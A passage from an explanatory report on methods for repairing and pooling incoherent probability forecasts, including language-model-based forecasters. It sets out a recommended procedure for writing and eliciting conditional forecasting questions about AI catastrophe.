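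The improvement also depends on the measure. Predd and colleagues calculated the average forecast for events that happened minus the average for events that did not. In four of the five sets, repairing the whole panel's forecasts together did worse on this measure than repairing each person's forecasts separately.

### Giving coherent people more weight

The distance between a person's original and repaired forecasts measures how incoherent that person is. If coherent people also tend to know more, an organiser can improve a group's forecast by giving them more weight. A common formula is

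weight = e^(−β × distance)

where distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes. The organiser chooses β. Everyone counts equally when β is 0, and only the most coherent people matter when it is very large.

Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, added weights to the scalable method that penalize changes to a credible person's forecast more heavily. They used nearly half a million forecasts that about 16,000 people made about events related to the 2008 US presidential election. The weighted versions were significantly more accurate than the unweighted ones and took about as long to run.

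*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski et al., 2013) weights each person's forecast of an event by how coherent their answers to related questions are. In the experiments, 58 students gave probabilities for four statements on each of 60 topics. For example, they gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the Moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was.

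*The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues) reanalysed these answers and found that weighting cut the average absolute error by up to 21.4% compared with equal weights. That figure is the best result from many combinations of formula, β and group size. It comes from a β of 100 and simulated groups of 100, drawn with replacement from about 30 students.

Weighting helped more when the four statements on a topic were far apart than when they came one after another. Collins and colleagues suggest that people who know the answer stay coherent even when they can't see the earlier questions, while people who are guessing do not. When the statements appear together, a person can make the numbers fit without knowing anything about the topic. So showing people all the linked questions at once will probably produce more coherent answers, but their coherence will reveal less about who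 is well informed. A person's coherence on the other 59 topics was also a weak guide to their accuracy on a given topic, so coherence doesn't seem to be a general sign of skill.

The method suits AI catastrophe poorly for two reasons. First, nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe, whereas some of the students knew who first walked on the Moon. A confident forecaster can give coherent probabilities and still be wrong. Second, the distance measure favours people who give low probabilities. Suppose a sceptic gives extinction 0.2% and catastrophe 0.1%, while a worried forecaster gives 20% and 10%. Both rate extinction twice as likely as catastrophe, but their distances are 0.0007 and 0.071. The sceptic therefore gets twice the worried forecaster's weight with a β of 10, and more than a thousand times with a β of 100. Measuring distance in log-odds would remove most of this bias.

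### Why conditional forecasts are harder to repair

The theorem and the methods above rely on convexity, meaning the average of two coherent sets of forecasts is also coherent. Conditional forecasts break this property because their coherence rules multiply one forecast by another, which is why averaging the answers of Ada, Ben and Cleo produced a contradiction.

The geometric argument then fails, because moving to the nearest coherent set can take the forecasts further from what happens. With many linked conditions, a solver may also stop at a set that is better than nearby sets but not the best available.

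The scalable method avoids the problem by using joint probabilities. An organiser can multiply each person's P(B) by their P(U | B), repair the joint forecasts, and then divide by P(B). This works badly if the condition is rare, for the same reason that dividing market prices does. If P(B) is 2% and P(U | B) is 30%, the joint forecast is 0.6%, and lowering it by half a percentage point cuts the conditional forecast to 5%.

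Collins and colleagues kept the conditional forecasts and used a solver for nonlinear constraints, repairing conditional and unconditional estimates separately to make the problem manageable. They believed they were the first to apply the coherent approximation principle to such estimates. Their data came from 2,858 people who calculated probabilities about two species of turtle from others the researchers supplied. Weighting by coherence usually helped, but people could be coherent only if they calculated correctly, so the test provides little evidence about forecasting. The researchers also counted distances of up to 0.01 as zero to allow for rounding, so estimates of 2% for extinction and 1% for catastrophe would count as coherent.

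Paleka and colleagues instead reuse the imaginary trader from their coherence checks. They replace the original forecasts with the coherent prices that guarantee the trader the largest profit. For most rules, a computer has to find them by gradually moving all the prices so that the profit grows equally in every possible outcome, until it can grow no further. For the product rule, an exact formula gives the prices.

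### One contradiction, repaired in different ways

Suppose a forecaster says that P(B) is 40%, P(U | B) is 30% and P(U and B) is 4%. The first two imply a joint probability of 12%, three times the direct answer. The formula of Paleka and colleagues simplifies to a calculation that anyone can do by hand. The repaired joint probability comes first:

new odds of "U and B" = √(odds of 12% × odds of 4%)

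The odds are 0.136 and 0.042, so the new odds are 0.075, or a probability of 7.0%. The remaining 93.0% is split between futures without B and futures with B but not U. Their probabilities were 60% and 28% in the original forecasts, and keeping the same ratio gives 63.4% and 29.6%. P(B) is therefore 7.0% + 29.6%, or 36.6%, and P(U | B) is 7.0 / 36.6, or 19.2%.

The logarithmic scores of the three forecasts now add up to 0.023 more than before, whatever happens. Individual forecasts can still score much worse. If B and U both happen, the conditional forecast's score falls by 0.45 and the joint forecast's score rises by 0.56.

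Least squares looks for the values of p and q that minimise

(p − 0.40)² + (q − 0.30)² + (pq − 0.04)²

and gives quite different answers.

| | P(B) | P(U given B) | P(U and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 40% | 30% | 4% |
| Closed-form repair | 36.6% | 19.2% | 7.0% |
| Least squares | 38.2% | 27.5% | 10.5% |
| Least squares, with the conditional term multiplied by p | 38.5% | 24.5% | 9.5% |

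Plain least squares also loses the guarantee. If B happens without U, the total Brier score of the three forecasts worsens from 0.452 to 0.469. The method counts the conditional forecast's error in full, although that forecast is scored only if B happens. Multiplying the middle term by p corrects this, and the repaired forecasts in the last row score 0.004 better than the originals in every case.

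Most of the remaining difference comes from how each method treats small probabilities. Least squares gives a one-percentage-point change the same penalty at 4% as at 40%. Under the logarithmic measure, the penalty for a small change to a forecast p is roughly the square of the change divided by p(1 − p), so it is about six times as large at 4% as at 40%. The direct answer of 4% therefore has more influence on the closed-form repair.

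The gap widens as the probabilities shrink. If the original forecasts are 40%, 3% and 0.1%, the closed-form repair gives a joint probability of 0.35% and least squares gives 1.05%, three times as high. Least squares can also reduce a risk's probability to zero. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to extinction, 9% to a lesser AI catastrophe and 94% to neither, a total of 104%. The least-squares repair is 0%, 7.5% and 92.5%. Shifting all three log-odds by the same amount instead gives 0.76%, 7.0% and 92.2%.

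Least squares is the natural choice if forecasters' errors have the same typical size, in percentage points, at every probability. That seems wrong for rare events, because someone who says 1% is probably off by ten points less often than someone who says 50%. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) suggests measuring conflict with a logarithmic distance, the binary version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the study of conditional trees used to value questions.

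Even then, somebody has to choose a direction, because this distance from one forecast to another differs from the distance back. If the same question gets answers of 0.1% and 2%, measuring from the repaired forecast to the originals gives 0.45%, the geometric mean of the odds. Measuring from the originals to the repaired forecast gives the plain average, 1.05%. Paleka and colleagues' method corresponds to the first direction, in which a careless answer very close to zero pulls the result down a long way and no other evidence can move an answer of exactly zero.

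### A forecaster that repairs itself

Paleka and colleagues also built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that applies their repair automatically. When someone asks it a question, it writes related questions, gets a language model's answer to each, repairs the whole set, and returns the repaired answer to the original question. It can also repeat the process, using its own repaired answers in place of the model's.

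They tested versions based on GPT-4o mini with up to four rounds of repair. The table shows average incoherence on questions from news articles after four rounds, measured by the trader's guaranteed profit.

| Rule used for the repair | Negation | Rewording | Total probability | Product rule | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.062 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
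| Rewording | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.071 | 0.175 |
| Negation and rewording | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.077 | 0.202 |
| Total probability | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.173 |

Every version became more coherent on the rule it used. But repairing negations doubled the violations of the product rule and made the forecasts less accurate, probably because the model answers negated questions badly and the repair spreads those errors to its better answers. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy or coherence on other rules.

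The version based on total probability is a partial exception. It reduced the average violation of all ten rules and lowered the Brier score by about 6%. This is mildly encouraging for conditional questions, since each repair uses forecasts of a condition and of the outcome with and without it. However, this is one result from one small, now outdated model, and more rounds did not improve accuracy further.

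ArbitrageForecaster doesn't guarantee coherence even under the rule it applies. Suppose the model answers 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording, and 70% to a rewording of that rewording. ArbitrageForecaster combines the first two answers into about 55% for the original question and the last two into about 65% for the first rewording, so the two forecasts still disagree. Using all ten rules would take 49 calls to a language model per question, and four rounds would take 49⁴, or nearly six million. Repairing the forecasts for a fixed list of questions together, in a single step, avoids both problems.

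### Reading the reasons behind the forecasts

Mathematical repairs use only the forecast probabilities, but the model that Yuan and colleagues trained also uses the reasoning behind them. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes related ones, and a version of GPT-5.1 with web search provides a probability and an explanation for every question in the group. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads the whole group, which averages about seven questions, and assigns each question a new probability. Its training reward gave about equal weight to accuracy, coherence and closeness to the original forecasts.

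The test used 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026. The table shows how much each method changed the Brier score and the violations of the rule for nested events.

| Method | Brier score | Nesting violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −83% |
| Trained model, without the coherence reward | −9.7% | −37% |
| Trained model, reading ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −50% |
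| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −53% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, reading the same reasoning | −5.8% | −2% |
| Least-squares projection | −2.8% | −100% |

The trained model's advantage over averaging ten runs could be chance (p = 0.21). The second and third rows suggest that coherence contributed little to the improvement in accuracy. The model did just as well without a reward for coherence, and almost as well when it saw no related questions. Most of the benefit seems to come from training a model to weigh several explanations, which an organiser could do without asking linked questions.

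Some of the remaining contradictions are large by the standards of catastrophe forecasts. The average squared error on negations fell from 0.047 to 0.005, so the probabilities of a typical event and its opposite still added up to about seven percentage points more or less than 100%.

The study didn't test conditional forecasts, because its constraints covered only negations, partitions and nested events. The same approach might work for them, because a written explanation can show whether a forecaster has confused P(U | B) with P(U and B). But the model learned partly from thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, which aren't available for AI catastrophe.

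### When a repair hides the real problem

All these methods assume that the forecasters understood the questions and that the person running the program described the links between them correctly. The forecaster who said 40%, 30% and 4% may have misread "the chance of U if B happens" as "the chance that B happened if U does". If so, the 30% is P(B | U), and the correct P(U | B) is 4 / 40, or 10%. None of the repairs in the table comes close to that figure, and all of them change the other two forecasts, which were right. Asking the forecaster what the 30% meant would have solved the problem.

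Errors in definitions are harder to spot because the repaired numbers look consistent. A program that wrongly treated every collapse below 5,000 people as an extinction would move Metaculus's 2% and 1% forecasts from October 2025 to about 1.5% each, although the two questions define different events. Yuan and colleagues had people check 50 groups of automatically written questions for each type of link. The checkers found no errors, but 50 groups are too few to rule out an error rate of nearly 6%. Small differences in deadline, cause and threshold matter so much in questions about AI catastrophe that someone needs to read every pair before trusting a repair.

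Adjusting forecasts to make them coherent is most defensible when one person has answered questions with matching definitions and the gaps are small enough to come from rounding or a slight change of mind. A gap between people may be a real disagreement. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the two sides' final medians were 0.12% and 20%. Least squares would combine them into 10%, and the geometric mean of the odds would give 1.7%. Either number could go into a coherent set of forecasts, but a reader who saw only that set would not know that the two sides' medians differed by a factor of more than 100.

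## A recommended procedure for conditional questions about AI catastrophe

By planning the questions as one set and putting all of them to the same people, organisers can prevent many of the misreadings and mismatched definitions that a repair would hide. The table sets out nine steps for this. Nobody has tested the steps together, and most of the evidence for them concerns whether answers are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate.

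| Step | What it prevents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix one outcome, one deadline and one rule for blaming AI | Combining forecasts of different events | Strong: Metaculus forecasts show the problem repeatedly |
| 2. Choose conditions that resolve within a few years, could go either way and form a partition | Uninformative conditions and missing routes to the outcome | Mathematical for the partition, small studies for the rest |
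| 3. Say whether forecasters observe the condition or suppose that someone imposes it | Mistaking a warning sign for a cause | Mathematical, with few tests on people |
| 4. State the order of events | Catastrophes that count in no branch | Reasoning only |
| 5. Ask the same people, in one session, for P(B), P(U given B), P(U given not B) and, separately, P(U) | Combinations that nobody believes | Strong for using the same people, moderate for one session |
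| 6. Offer counts or odds for small probabilities | Rounding up to 1% and confusing types of probability | Moderate for students, weak for AI risk |
| 7. Show people their contradictions and let them choose what to change | Repairs that alter the wrong number | Weak: one small study, with no comparison group |
| 8. Average joint probabilities, then derive the conditional ones | Gaps that pooling creates | Mathematical |
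| 9. Publish individual answers, dates and the size of any repair | Hidden disagreement and figures nobody can check | Reasoning, plus several published errors |

### One outcome, written once

Every question in the set should use the same text for U, word for word. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's "Clairvoyance Test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether the event happened. Metaculus thinks "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" would struggle to pass, since it is unclear how to tell one kind of AI goal from another. "Caused by AI" is just as vague without a rule. McCaslin and colleagues took their rule from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which counts an event if it would have been extremely unlikely without AI's substantial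 involvement in the year before. The rule leaves hard cases, such as a war that breaks out two years after an AI system destabilises a government, but forecasters can at least see the cutoff.

Ordinary words can also be ambiguous. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to decide. Deadlines also need to be precise, and Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* calls for absolute dates instead of phrases such as "in this century".

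Question writers should name a fallback in case their data source disappears, and someone to decide hard cases. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, proposes a "resolution council" whose members give their best judgment when no source settles a question. *Systematizing Epistemics* recommends making a question's intent clear where possible, which would help such a council decide. There may be nobody left to resolve a question about extinction, so precise wording there mainly helps forecasters understand the event. For conditions that resolve by 2030, it also affects their scores.

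### Choosing the conditions

A condition has little value of information if its outcome is already nearly certain. A probability between 10% and 90% is a reasonable rule of thumb, though no study has tested those limits. McCaslin and colleagues' writers chose the wording of each question by drafting several versions and comparing how much of the original idea each one captured, how practical it was to check and how much mental effort it required.

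Small differences in wording can decide whether a question is informative. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) asked eight language models to write questions whose answers should move the prices of 293 Polymarket questions. The models often had similar ideas, but among closely similar pairs of questions with numerical thresholds, 84% used different numbers and 24% resolved differently. For a market on the return of jewels stolen from the Louvre, one model asked whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another asked whether they would arrest *and charge* one. The price moved when police arrested two suspects but hardly moved when the charges followed four days later, so the second question captured almost none of the price movement.

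Using several thresholds protects against choosing a single one badly. Asking whether the worst AI accident by 2030 does at least $1 billion, $10 billion or $100 billion of damage divides the possible outcomes into four ranges. These form a partition, meaning that they cover every outcome without overlapping. Conditions that aren't divided this way can easily overlap. *AI safety forecasting questions* asks how the risk of an AI takeover differs if AI can automate all cognitive labour by 2040 or by 2065. Any future that meets the first deadline also meets the second, and neither covers a future in which AI reaches that ability later or never. The periods "by 2040", "2041 to 2065" and "later or never" would fix both problems.

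An action, such as an AI law taking effect, makes a better condition than an announcement, such as a government promising to regulate AI. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, found that when a large institution had announced a plan, questions about whether it would follow through within three months almost always resolved No. Dai and colleagues suspect that questions about statements of intent can coincide with price movements without revealing much about the final outcome.

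Metaculus also avoids questions that reward harmful acts, spread dangerous information or could influence the event itself, with some exceptions for questions of wide public interest. Offering a large cash prize for correctly predicting an AI accident would be a bad idea, as would publishing a detailed list of ways to cause one.

### What forecasters should suppose

*AI safety forecasting questions* offers two ways to handle what the condition leaves open in a question about whether a large new model would copy itself across the internet. Forecasters could imagine the median scenario for safety work, regulation and so on, or they could average over all scenarios, weighting each by its probability. The first is easier, but only the second gives answers consistent with the law of total probability. Suppose the risk given B is 0.5% in nine scenarios out of ten and 30% in the tenth. Someone who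 imagines the median scenario will answer 0.5%, but P(U | B) is 3.45%.

The wording should also distinguish observing B from imposing it. "Suppose you learn that B happened" is right for estimating the total risk. For choosing a policy, the wording could instead be "suppose governments adopt the policy tomorrow for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI looks". Metaculus encourages users to pair questions even when a third factor drives both, which is suitable for estimating total risk but not for choosing a policy.

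The closest recent precedent for the whole procedure is the May and June survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). For many questions about AI harms, the institute asked its standing panel to consider specific scenarios for AI progress, so that it could "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress. The word "partially" is appropriate because a world with rapid progress probably also differs in investment, regulation and competition between countries.

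The order of events matters because the outcome can happen before the condition resolves. In one of its early examples, Metaculus asked whether TikTok's US business would be sold to a US entity before 2024 if the US did not ban the app before 2024. A sale could happen first and remove the reason for a ban, so the forecast partly reflects how a sale would affect the chance of a ban. In questions about AI, a catastrophe in 2029 might lead organisers to annul a condition due to resolve at the end of 2030, which would remove the catastrophe from both branches. Experts in an earlier Forecasting Research Institute survey put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, which would be 15% of a total risk of 2%. It is better to resolve the condition based on what had happened before the catastrophe began, so that every future falls into exactly one branch.

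### Collecting the answers

The form should ask for P(U) first, on its own page, and then for P(B), P(U | B) and P(U | not B). The organiser could calculate P(U) from the other three answers, but would then have nothing to compare the result with. McCaslin and colleagues did not ask for P(U | not B), so their software could test only whether P(U) was at least P(B) × P(U | B). A person who answers 20% for B, 15% for U given B and 3.2% for U passes that test. Those answers imply a 0.25% risk of U without B, and the organiser can only find out whether the person believes this by asking.

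The format of the questions needs as much thought as their wording. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) reports on a project that needed several thousand conditional probabilities about oesophageal cancer. Comparing each event with a lottery took far too long, and the medical experts found many of the lotteries hard to imagine. They also struggled with mathematical notation, and when they marked several answers on one line, they seemed to space the marks to look neat. A form for AI experts should therefore use full sentences and give each answer its own box.

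*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests using counts to express probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals. It warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, because readers can take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500. The advice is for people presenting numbers, but forecasters could make the same mistake when comparing their own answers. Using the same denominator throughout and showing the matching percentage beside each answer avoids this mistake.

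No format is known to reveal what people really believe about tiny risks. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* notes that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight when asked about them. Sample odds, such as the chance of death by lightning, may have contributed to the 750,000-fold gap in the survey of college graduates. Organisers can leave out such examples, randomly assign respondents to answer in counts or percentages, and publish the results for each format separately. Readers would then know how much the estimates depend on the format, though not which format is right.

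### A worked question set

The following set has one outcome and two conditions. All times are in UTC.

- **Outcome (U).** Before January 1, 2100, AI kills at least 10% of the people alive at the start of some period of five years or less. AI counts as the cause if the deaths would have been extremely unlikely without its substantial involvement in the year before they began.
- **Incident (B).** Between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2030, an AI system acts in a way that neither its developer nor its user intended, and this kills at least 100 people or does at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 dollars.
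- **Automated research (C).** By December 31, 2030, one developer's AI systems complete at least half of 50 randomly chosen AI research projects without human help. Each project would take a skilled researcher at least a month.

An official investigation settles B, and an outside evaluator's published test settles C. If either is missing, a council of five people, named in advance, decides by March 31, 2031. Without the council, C would resolve No just because nobody ran the test. If the deaths that count towards U begin before the end of 2030, both conditions resolve on the evidence up to the day before they begin. An accident that grows directly into the catastrophe therefore counts as "no incident", because it gave no separate warning.

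The form asks four questions:

1. Imagine 1,000 futures that seem equally likely to you. In how many does the outcome happen?
2. In how many of the 1,000 is there an incident?
3. Now imagine 1,000 futures that all have an incident. In how many does the outcome happen?
4. Now imagine 1,000 futures that all have no incident. In how many does the outcome happen?

The instructions tell people to suppose they learn only how the incident question resolved and to average over everything else. Anyone who needs to express smaller probabilities can switch all four answers to futures out of a million.

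One respondent answers 20, 200, 150 and 10, so P(U) is 2%, P(B) is 20%, P(U | B) is 15% and P(U | not B) is 1%. The software then applies the last three answers to the original 1,000 futures.

| | Futures | Futures with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 200 | 30 |
| No incident | 800 | 8 |
| Total from the two branches | 1,000 | 38 |
| Direct answer | 1,000 | 20 |

The branches imply 3.8%, almost twice the direct answer, and the 3% from the incident branch alone already exceeds 2%. The software displays this table and asks which answers the person would like to change. If asked for help, it lists what each answer would have to become if the other three stayed the same:

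- P(U) would rise to 3.8%.
- P(U | B) would fall to 6%.
- P(B) would fall to about 7%.
- P(U | not B) would have to be negative, so changing it alone cannot work.

Suppose the respondent rereads the definition of an incident. They had pictured an AI system killing thousands of people while trying to seize power, but the definition also covers a software failure that costs $10 billion and hurts nobody. They lower P(U | B) from 15% to 8%. The outcome now occurs in 16 futures in one branch and 8 in the other, or 2.4% of all futures, and the respondent accepts this as their new P(U).

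The form then divides each branch by the second condition. The respondent expects automated research in 60% of the futures with an incident and 50% of those without one, and gives a risk of catastrophe for each of the four combinations.

| | Futures | Risk of the outcome | Futures with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident and automated research | 120 | 10% | 12 |
| Incident only | 80 | 5% | 4 |
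| Automated research only | 400 | 1.5% | 6 |
| Neither | 400 | 0.5% | 2 |

The first two rows must add up to the 16 futures from the incident branch, and the last two to the 8 from the other branch, as they do here. The organiser can calculate the forecasts for automated research without asking any more questions. P(C) is 52%, and the risk is 3.5% with automated research and 1.25% without it. For this person, the incident question's value of information is more than four times that of the automation question.

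### Pooling and publishing

A sceptic who expects incidents to be common but harmless might put P(B) at 60%, P(U | B) at 0.5% and P(U | not B) at 0.1%.

| | First respondent | Sceptic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(B) | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| P(U and B) | 1.6% | 0.30% | 0.95% |
| P(U and not B) | 0.8% | 0.04% | 0.42% |
| P(U) | 2.4% | 0.34% | 1.37% |

Dividing 0.95% by 40% gives a group forecast of 2.4% for U given B, and dividing 0.42% by 60% gives 0.7% for U without B. Averaging the two people's conditional forecasts directly would put P(U) at 2.03% instead of 1.37%, the same kind of gap as with Ada, Ben and Cleo.

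Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) uses part of this method. It gives medians for the first step of its expert forecasts but means for the second and third, so that each distribution adds up to 100%. Multiplying a first-step median by a second-step mean could still give a number that doesn't match the experts' average view.

Logarithmic pooling of the same two sets of forecasts is also coherent, but it puts P(U) at just under 1%. Organisers should publish both this figure and the average, along with the individual answers behind them, under pseudonyms if necessary, so that readers can see that one person is at 2.4% and the other at 0.34%. They should also give the date of each answer and both the original and revised versions. The first respondent's record would show an initial gap of 1.8 percentage points, or 0.66 in log-odds, and a change to two answers after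 rereading a definition. If software repaired any forecasts that people declined to revise, organisers should report how much it changed them.

### Reusing forecasts that already exist

Many analysts can't run a survey and have only the forecasts that platforms display, which they can't match by person. They can still avoid the worst mistakes with a shorter checklist:

1. Read the full resolution criteria and match the outcome, the rule for blaming AI and the deadline. If they differ, say which way the difference would push the result.
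2. Use forecasts from dates as close together as possible, and give the dates and the number of forecasters.
3. Add the branch in which the condition does not happen. If nobody has forecast it, call the result a lower bound.
4. Repeat the calculation with the lower and upper quartiles.
5. Compare the result with any direct forecast of the same outcome.
6. Never present the product by itself.

For the first two links of the Ragnarök chain, an analyst could report that medians from October 2025 and June 2026 imply about an 8% chance that AI causes a 10% fall in population by 2100. The analyst could add that earlier quartiles imply anything from 1% to 40%, and that the 8% excludes an AI catastrophe that follows some other disaster. The analyst should also give the 2022 tournament's median direct forecasts for nearly the same event, which were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts.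 The 1% to 40% range shows how uncertain the 8% is, but it is not a confidence interval, because it is calculated on the assumption that someone low on one question is also low on the other.

When a link is missing, an analyst may be able to add it. Metaculus lets users propose a conditional pair from any two existing yes-or-no questions, including those inside a group. The pair would supply both branches, but the people who answer it may not be those who forecast the original questions.

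### Drafting questions with language models

Language models can already do much of the question writing. Bosse and colleagues used AI agents to draft 14,073 questions from news articles and company reports. Other agents checked each draft for quality, ambiguity and whether software could resolve it. Filtering and removing duplicates left 1,499 questions. A human forecaster carefully resolved 100 of these and found three that needed annulling. Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of about 4%, compared with 8% on Metaculus, but their interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so it is uncertain whether their rate is lower.

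Those questions resolved within about three months and mostly concerned policy, markets and world news. The agents struggled to confirm that an event had not happened when the press would not have covered it, which is a reason to prefer conditions that would make headlines, like the incident above. Bosse and colleagues leave conditional questions to future work. They found that researching three to five subquestions before answering the main question improved Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132, but this improvement could come entirely from the extra research rather than from splitting up the question.

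Choosing informative questions is harder than writing clear ones. In tests by Dai and colleagues, questions written by the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, resolved at moments when prices moved by an average of 0.016 bits of information. The corresponding figure was 0.007 bits for randomly chosen moments and 0.129 bits for the best moments in hindsight. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. Newer models may do better, but Dai and colleagues could not fairly test the latest ones on events those models might already know about.

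For now, models seem most useful for drafting many versions of a condition and looking for loopholes in them. *Best practices for question writing* lists failures to look for, including ambiguity, "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways". The automated research question has such a loophole. A developer could train its systems on the 50 test projects, so the evaluator should choose the projects only after the developer has submitted its systems. Question writers should then use human forecasts to choose which conditions to keep.

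### Costs of the procedure

The full procedure requires four answers per respondent for one condition, ten for two, and 22 for three. McCaslin and colleagues asked for about 20 minutes per condition, so even two conditions could take an hour or more once people have to consider every combination. Most surveys should stop at two. Survey designers could also save time by following McCaslin and colleagues' recommendation to turn only one or two ideas from each interview into full questions. Training can be short, since people in their study needed only about ten minutes to learn how a conditional tree works.

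Prompting respondents about contradictions can create false agreement, because a tired respondent may simply replace P(U) with the total on the screen without thinking further. The total is not necessarily more accurate. In Potash's tests of language models, the answer built from parts was closer to the truth than the direct one less than half the time. Keeping the original answers lets readers see how often respondents changed them to match the total. Organisers could also delay the prompt for a random quarter of respondents until they have answered every question, which would show how much early prompts affect later answers.

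Conditions can also go out of date quickly. *AI safety forecasting questions*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, asks when AI will reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind's systems reached it in 2024. The automated research condition could become nearly certain well before 2030, leaving very little probability on the "no" branch. Reviewing the set every six months and replacing any condition whose average probability has moved outside 10% to 90% would reduce this problem. The replacement should be a new question, because editing the old one would change the meaning of existing forecasts.

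If a condition happens early, organisers can still use it by asking the same people for P(U) again and comparing the answers with the P(U | B) they gave beforehand. McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing this as their questions begin to resolve in 2030. People will have learned other things in the meantime, so one person's mismatch proves little. But if a whole group said that an incident would triple its estimate, and the estimate then barely changed, the group's remaining conditional forecasts would deserve much less trust.
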